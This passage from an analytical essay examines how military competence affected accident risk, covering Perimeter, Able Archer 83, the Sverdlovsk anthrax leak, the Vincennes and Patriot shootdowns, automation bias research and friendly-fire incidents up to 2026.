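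Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system, was meant to allow retaliation after a decapitating strike. Former Soviet officers who worked on it have described how it operated. Leaders had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were down, the duty crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting firing orders to the remaining missiles.

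The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in November 1984 and put it into service early in 1985, so it played no part in Able Archer. Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Popular accounts often describe a machine that could fire by itself, but Valery Yarynich, one of the officers involved, maintained that Soviet planners had rejected a fully automatic version. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check how it works now or when leaders would activate it.

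Perimeter reduced the pressure on leaders to act on a doubtful warning, but it also created a new way for an accident to cause a war. Once leaders had activated it, an accidental nuclear explosion and a communications failure might together have looked like a decapitating strike, much as SAC might have mistaken a detonation at Thule for an attack. Secrecy also limited any value it had as a deterrent. The system became publicly known only in 1993, and it could not deter planners who did not know that it assured retaliation.

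### What happened during Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was the last part of Autumn Forge, a series of NATO exercises in which 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Able Archer itself was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters mainly exchange messages. In the script, the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO answered with a few nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, then with an all-out attack when these failed to stop the invasion.

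Planners made the 1983 version of the annual exercise more realistic. They changed the message formats for releasing nuclear weapons and moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. Some crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars with dummy warheads on board. These changes improved the training but also made the exercise look more like preparation for war. In February 1984 a colonel wrote in a confidential Soviet military journal that NATO's exercises of the previous year had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. As a precaution, Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had stayed out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

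The *Editorial Note* reproduces a memorandum of January 1989 in which Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe during the scare, described the Soviet response. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to the whole force. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

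A second American report, dated 2 December, said that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". According to the advisory board, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to combat units. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

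When Perroots learned of the alert in East Germany, his commander asked whether American forces should raise their own. He advised against it because the evidence was too weak. He did not yet know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, and later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Faster and more complete intelligence might have led a careful officer to order an alert, which Soviet officers could have mistaken for the preparations they were looking for. CIA staff who answered Perroots's memorandum thought another officer in his place could have done this. They wanted commanders to receive better assessments of the rival's intentions and faster reports of what its forces were doing.

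### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed after studying hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

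Miles argues that the board relied too much on Western evidence and on Gordievsky. No document has confirmed Gordievsky's story of an alarmed telegram from Moscow. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

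Miles also looks at the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which Soviet doctrine required to be involved in a pre-emptive strike. It had held an emergency meeting in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Later that month it decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Leaders who had just feared a nuclear attack would have been unlikely to relax the rules so soon afterwards.

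His argument from timing is weaker. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. But according to the board, the halt in flights lasted until 10 November, and Perroots recalled that photographs from about 9 November still showed fully armed fighters. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. Miles gives 7 to 11 November, while Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November. A 1984 British report gives 2 to 11 November, but *War Scare* (2017), a letter in the journal *Survival*, rejects those dates, citing an American after-action report.

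Perroots's memorandum became public in February 2021, after Miles published his article. A month later Miles repeated his view in an essay, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). The memorandum strengthens the evidence that Soviet air units prepared nuclear weapons, but it cannot show why. They may have feared an attack, or wanted NATO to see they were ready. The CIA staff added that Andropov may have exaggerated the threat to win the army's support for his leadership.

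There is therefore good evidence that some Soviet forces took unusual and dangerous precautions, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike. A war would probably have needed several more steps, such as an American alert, a stronger Soviet one and then an accident. Soviet orders to the 4th Air Army could settle much of the remaining dispute, but the relevant Russian archives are closed. On the American side, the State Department removed 15 pages, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive republished the pages in November 2025.

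Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, accepts most of Miles's history of Able Archer but doubts that it shows nuclear rivals are hard to provoke by mistake. Soviet observers had watched similar exercises for years, so this one may have been too familiar to test how leaders behave when they are truly afraid.

### Strength that calms both sides

An optimist can reply that the Soviet Union felt threatened because it had too little competence of its own, not because of competence as such. With quieter submarines and safer communications, it would have worried less about the Pershing II. Forces that can survive an attack take great skill to build, and they reassure both sides, because a state that can wait before responding is less likely to fire by mistake. The United States gave up its armed bomber patrols partly because it had such forces.

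This reply is right about skill at protecting a state's own weapons, which gives both sides more time to decide, but skill at finding and destroying a rival's weapons leaves the rival with less.

| Capability | Effect on its owner | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet submarines, mobile missiles | Can wait out a doubtful warning | Keeps its own second strike |
| Command links that survive an attack | Need not delegate or hurry | Has less reason to fear a hasty launch |
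| Fast, accurate missiles aimed at silos and bunkers | Might limit the damage in a war | Must decide faster, delegate or automate |
| Tracking of missile submarines | Might disarm the rival | Loses confidence in its safest weapons |
| A nationwide missile shield | Might survive a weakened retaliation | Fears that its surviving missiles would not get through |

Supporters of counterforce argue that the ability to limit damage also makes a state's threats more believable, and so deters deliberate attacks. Even if so, a weapon that deters a planned war can still make a mistaken one more likely. The same weapon can also affect the two sides differently. A submarine armed with Trident D-5 missiles is very hard to find, so its owner can wait before launching, but the missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos, so a rival may feel pressure to launch quickly.

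## The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979

The Soviet Union, which feared American science as well as American missiles, built up a huge biological weapons programme in the 1970s, although the United States had closed its own. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The accident did not escalate, because the dead were Soviet citizens and no foreign government had to decide within minutes what had happened. Since r in the four-factor formula was close to zero, the case is mainly about how competence affects accidents themselves.

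### Racing a programme that had closed

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson had campaigned against it, and Cross (2021) recounts that Henry Kissinger, a former colleague of Meselson, took Meselson's reports to Nixon, who found them convincing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes a simpler reason, that the weapons "lacked military usefulness". The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, but American and Soviet negotiators worked out a final text without the British provisions for on-site inspection and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

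By then Soviet leaders had decided to break it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates their approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Together, at least seven or eight reserve plants could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

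Zilinskas traces the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. It had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological programme, had to answer officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering let him argue that the enemy would have no vaccine or treatment for a secret new germ. This account rests mostly on interviews with scientists who were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, and the official documents are still secret.

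Suspicion of the United States also helped. KGB officers told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on, because an exaggerated threat brought in money.

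American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deception had been too clever.

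Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, suggested that the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee documents, which never mention the deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Both statements could be true if the false reports increased the amount of anthrax but did not cause the programme.

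### The release

The Sverdlovsk plant stood inside Compound 19, a military site where the army had worked on biological weapons since 1949. The plant's main purpose was to mass-produce germs for weapons. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

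Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, gave PBS Frontline the same explanation. But he heard it from colleagues, and he dates the release to 30 March, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. The evidence from the victims points to Monday 2 April. A forgotten filter is a plausible cause, but no public record confirms it.

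On 2 April a north-north-westerly wind blew from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It carried the spores from Compound 19 over an army base, a neighbourhood of small houses and a ceramics factory, then out into the countryside. The first people fell ill two days later. Those who died lived for an average of three days after their first symptoms.

Alibek told PBS Frontline that an opposite wind, blowing towards the rest of the city, could have killed hundreds of thousands. That estimate seems far too high. About 2 per cent of the workers in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres from the plant, died. If all 1.2 million people in the city had breathed in as much as those workers and died at the same rate, there would have been 24,000 deaths. The actual number would have been lower, because a narrow cloud could not have covered the whole city.

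### Mapping the victims

For thirteen years outsiders could not establish whether the anthrax had come from the air or from food. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city, by then renamed Yekaterinburg. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team rebuilt the case data from other sources because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead whose families were to receive compensation. The team compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

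These 77 patients included survivors but not all of the dead. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of them, and worked out where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. It mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes. This put 57 patients in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, bringing the total to 60 of 66. Of the other six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

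Five reservists helped to date the release. They lived and normally worked outside the affected part of the city, but attended classes that began on the morning of 2 April at the army base next to Compound 19. The wind blew along the strip that day, and on no other day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the weather reports showed a wind from that direction. Farther along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres away.

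One objection was that people kept falling ill for almost six weeks, long after the wind had changed. Meselson and colleagues reply that in experiments with monkeys, anthrax spores survived in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. A Russian official also argued that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the site. But a cloud widens as it travels and thins, so it reaches more people. The team calculated that the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres, but the total across its width fell only by a factor of 4. The team could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24.

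The map shows convincingly where the anthrax came from, but estimates of how much escaped vary widely. They depend on the dose that would kill 2 per cent of people, the share who died in the pipe shop. If people differ greatly in how easily they become infected, and 8,000 spores kill half of them, nine spores are enough to kill 2 per cent. If everyone is equally susceptible, each spore acts independently and it takes 45,000 to kill half, then killing 2 per cent takes about 1,300. The release may therefore have been anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

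### The tainted meat

In 1980 Soviet journals reported that people in the region had caught anthrax from infected animals and their meat. Two Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating meat. Meselson and three of his later co-authors thought the case plausible but wanted more evidence. The story was partly true, since livestock south of the city had died of anthrax. But the first animals with a documented diagnosis died on 5 April, three days after the wind that could have carried the spores to them.

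The military had not told even the civilian authorities what had happened, according to Dawn. Hospital officials heard only that they should prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and at least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to dates that Meselson and colleagues collected. Inspectors stopped vehicles coming from the south and burned uninspected meat, and posters warned against eating it. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, but the people who needed them were those who had been downwind.

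At least 27 of the 66 dead fell ill on 12 April or later, ten days or more after the release. If the plant had raised the alarm on 2 April instead of keeping the leak secret, doctors could have given antibiotics to the people downwind before those 27 had any symptoms. Some would probably have died anyway, because spores can outlast a short course of treatment, but the delay may have caused more deaths than the unusual strength of the leak.

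The cover-up continued for years inside the government. In late 1989 the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Soviet documents on what followed. In December officials decided to keep to the story of natural causes, although they hinted in their own memo at a link with the military site. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that exchanging information would contradict earlier Soviet claims. The foreign ministry gave in. In May 1990 a letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave a selective account of the programme.

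President Boris Yeltsin contradicted the official story in May 1992, when a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Later that year, the head of a committee created by Yeltsin again expressed doubt that the infection had come from the military site. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

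### What skill and secrecy did to safety

Good scientific work made a leak more dangerous, because the properties that make anthrax an effective weapon, a deadly strain and particles fine enough to stay in the air and reach the lungs, also let a tiny escape kill people kilometres away. The National Interest, following Alibek, reports that the plant made tons of powder a year from a strain the army had chosen for its deadliness. The highest estimate of the leak is one gram, a millionth of a ton, so the filters had to hold back more than 99.9999 per cent of each ton to prevent a leak that large.

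After Sverdlovsk, Soviet scientists worked on weapons that would make a leak more dangerous. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Alibek writes that he found a way to make a more potent anthrax weapon, so that an attack would need fewer spores. A leak of a given size would then do more harm. Other teams worked on antibiotic-resistant strains, which would have left doctors with few ways to treat victims of an accident. Leitenberg, however, concludes that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of germs without genetic changes. He also found no evidence for Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile, so Alibek's claims about the programme's achievements need caution.

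The evidence that pressure to produce caused the leak is weaker. Race models predict that competitors will cut corners, and running a plant for hours without a filter is consistent with that, but workers can also forget a filter without any pressure. Alibek recalls colonels complaining that as soon as they had one weapon ready, they were ordered to improve another. However, that conversation took place in 1988, nine years after the leak, and was about developing weapons rather than producing them.

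Secrecy did clearer damage, because while the official cause was contaminated meat, nobody could openly warn other plants about filters. SAC's history left out Goldsboro, but SAC could still discuss the crash internally, and Sandia's engineers could take the bombs apart. The Soviet army may also have sent out a secret warning about Sverdlovsk, since it soon closed the production plant and moved the work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had responded to an earlier accident in the same way. In 1937 a scientist unknowingly infected himself with plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died, and the government moved his institute to an island. Moving hazardous work away from a city protects its residents but does not make the work safer.

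Isolation does not always contain a germ either. The Soviet army tested its weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas writes that smallpox virus from one test drifted to a research ship and infected a scientist on board, who then infected 11 other people in the port of Aralsk, 5 of whom died. He dates the outbreak to 1972, while other accounts date it to the summer of 1971 and count ten cases and three deaths. No record of the test is public, so outsiders cannot check the claim that it caused the outbreak. Unlike anthrax, smallpox spreads from person to person, which made it the more dangerous agent in that respect.

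### Safer or only larger?

The optimists are right that a more careful plant would probably have avoided the accident at Sverdlovsk, since a switch that stops the machines when the filter is missing is simple engineering. They are also right that alerting the city's hospitals would have saved lives.

But the programme was less of a danger when its science was weak. The Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij recalled that it achieved so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Ovchinnikov's ability as a scientist and politician helped to revive it. The expansion that followed created many more places where a leak could happen, which could outweigh better safety at each of them. Sverdlovsk is an imperfect example, because the plant was older than the expansion and made a traditional weapon. The leak is evidence that the expansion added to the danger only if the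 expansion had increased the plant's anthrax production by 1979.

The United States lowered its risk of an accident more reliably by giving up its biological weapons. A country that does not make anthrax by the ton cannot have an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, however careless its workers are, although research on vaccines and other defences still carries some risk. Giving up the weapons took restraint more than skill. As with ending the armed bomber patrols, the United States sacrificed fairly little military strength, because it still had nuclear weapons to rely on.

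American restraint did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk. It may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret weapon gives a greater advantage over a rival that has none. The Soviet Union also had no good way to confirm that the Americans had stopped, because a tour of one emptied laboratory could not rule out work at others. Regular inspections might have eased Soviet doubts, and they would have made Compound 19 much harder to hide. British and American experts first visited Soviet biological weapons sites in January 1991, more than a year after Pasechnik's defection.

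## Air defence errors by advanced forces: the Vincennes and the Patriot

Unlike the Sverdlovsk leak, which killed Soviet citizens, a missile fired at the wrong aircraft may kill another country's citizens and give their government an immediate reason to retaliate. In July 1988 an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one. The cruiser and the batteries all had modern equipment and trained crews. The Vincennes crew misread correct information from their computer, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British aircraft believed incorrect information from theirs.

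### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The US Navy was in the Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The ship arrived in May 1988 with top readiness ratings but no combat experience.

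The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two of his superiors. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The cruiser and the frigate Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable on board the Vincennes.

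| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and the crew treats it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | A sailor reports the code of an F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
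| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles |

The F-14 report came from a reading of a transponder, a device on an aircraft that answers radio queries with a code. Flight 655 sent only the code 6760, in a mode that civil and military aircraft share. The sailor in charge of identification saw a second code, 1100, in a military mode, and the ship's intelligence linked this code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had aimed his equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and that the equipment kept receiving signals from there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It could then have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

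Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Only one officer is known to have called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He was also still fighting the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. The crew radioed warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but did not include the transponder code that would have told the airliner's pilot the warnings were for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to be listening.

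### What Aegis recorded and what people reported

Aegis stored its data on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare it with the crew's testimony.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | 6760 only | Also 1100, the F-14 code |
| Altitude around launch | Almost 13,000 feet, climbing | As low as 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

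The reports of descent came mainly from a petty officer whose own console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer had read out the shrinking distance and others had mistaken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two himself. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so some of the crew may have remembered it from the wrong moment.

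A second frigate, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain saw the plane at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar, and he knew that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his crew identified it as a regular passenger flight and said they had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. So even a ship without Aegis had the information needed to avoid the mistake. But the Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards it.

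Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and criticised Rogers's air-defence officer for passing it on without checking the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, was coming straight at him and had ignored every warning.

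The Navy disciplined nobody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators. The large screens in front of Rogers had not shown altitude, so he depended on people to read it out.

### Why Iran did not hit back

Iran called the shootdown deliberate and took its case to the UN Security Council and later to the International Court of Justice. It did not attack the US Navy in return. Two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that it had refused for a year. Iraq had been winning on land since April, and on 18 April American forces had sunk or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Some Iranian leaders took the loss of the airliner as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. Historians disagree about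 how much this influenced the decision to stop fighting. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

In the four-factor formula, r, the chance that an uncaught error leads to war, was low because Iran was exhausted. American skill at air defence did not affect it, but American naval power helped keep it low, because Iran had already lost ships fighting the US Navy in April. A government that had more ships left, or expected to win, might have retaliated against an attack it believed was deliberate.

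### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's flight path and other features with stored criteria. The system also queries the object's transponder. The crew then sees a symbol on the screen for the object's type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s writes in CNAS (2017) that it has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode a person orders each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

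Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft did not answer the transponder query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. An unencrypted code could still have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

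Two checks therefore gave the same wrong result, for unrelated reasons. The crew were fully trained and followed the rules, but their training emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Soon afterwards another Patriot battery tracked an American fighter by mistake. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and fired at its radar. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its computer had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers who saw a false missile track had told the battery to ready its launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

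The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, still called the Patriot's performance against missiles "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But the two friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of all engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

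The board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Battery crews also knew too little about what other units could see. Finally, the largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. When missiles are so rare, even an excellent computer will produce a worrying share of false targets. If it identified every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report nine real missiles and about four false ones.

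The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they had the skills to use it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had deteriorated because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

### Automation bias

People with automation bias may favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). Petrov escaped this bias in 1983 partly because he distrusted his warning system. The Tornado's destruction is only a partial example of it, because the Patriot crew had little contradictory information and had learned to trust the computer as a matter of doctrine.

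Laboratory experiments isolate the bias better. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although their gauges were always right and showed the error.

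Suppose these figures apply to an aid that misses 5 per cent of events. If the person checks independently and misses 3 per cent, the two together miss 0.15 per cent. If the person relies on the aid and misses 41 per cent of the events it misses, the two together miss about 2 per cent, almost fourteen times as many. The aid still helps, because a person working alone would miss 3 per cent.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a national-security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. Describing the adviser as more or less competent also affected the results. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory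 course could make an operator more prone to automation bias than no course at all.

This finding may not hold for military personnel, because the participants were civilians and there has been very little behavioural research on people in the military. In a survey experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point made decisions in a hypothetical military scenario, with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. Cadets are more like the people who would make these decisions than civilians are, but a questionnaire cannot reproduce the pressure of having a minute to respond to what may be an incoming missile.

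### Would automation have saved Flight 655?

Supporters of automation argue that machines, which do not get tired or frightened, would avoid the mistakes people make under fire. The Vincennes is their best example. The ship's Aegis system never recorded a descent or an F-14 code, and the lurching of the ship and the shouting would not have made a computer confuse altitude with distance.

However, Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Without the false F-14 report, the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An automatic system would also have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that fly towards the ship and do not answer. If the rule was to fire, the same people would have died. A rule to hold fire on climbing aircraft would have saved them, but an attacker who learned of it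 could exploit it.

Automation therefore removes errors of perception but leaves errors in the rules that designers write. The Patriot's designers were presumably neither tired nor afraid when they wrote its criteria, yet their description of a missile also fitted a Tornado. Such an error is present in every battery that runs the same software, whereas frightened people make different mistakes from one another. Unlike fear, however, a faulty rule can be corrected in every battery once engineers find it.

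### Mistaken shootdowns since 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ship's group, and the crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The downed jet's two airmen ejected and survived. An investigation blamed rapid missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy, which had found in 1988 that Rogers acted prudently, called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports.

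Three days later Russian air defences, which were on alert for Ukrainian drones, damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded close to the plane.

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reports that all six crew members survived and that Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot may have shot down all three, shortly after an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers. Many people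 had first assumed that a ground battery fired. Valduga's (2026) *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* reports that by September the Congressional Research Service also counted the aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

None of these incidents started a war between the countries involved. In the American and Kuwaiti cases, the victims were on the same side as the forces that fired, and Azerbaijan was not fighting Russia.

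### Skill, speed and expectation

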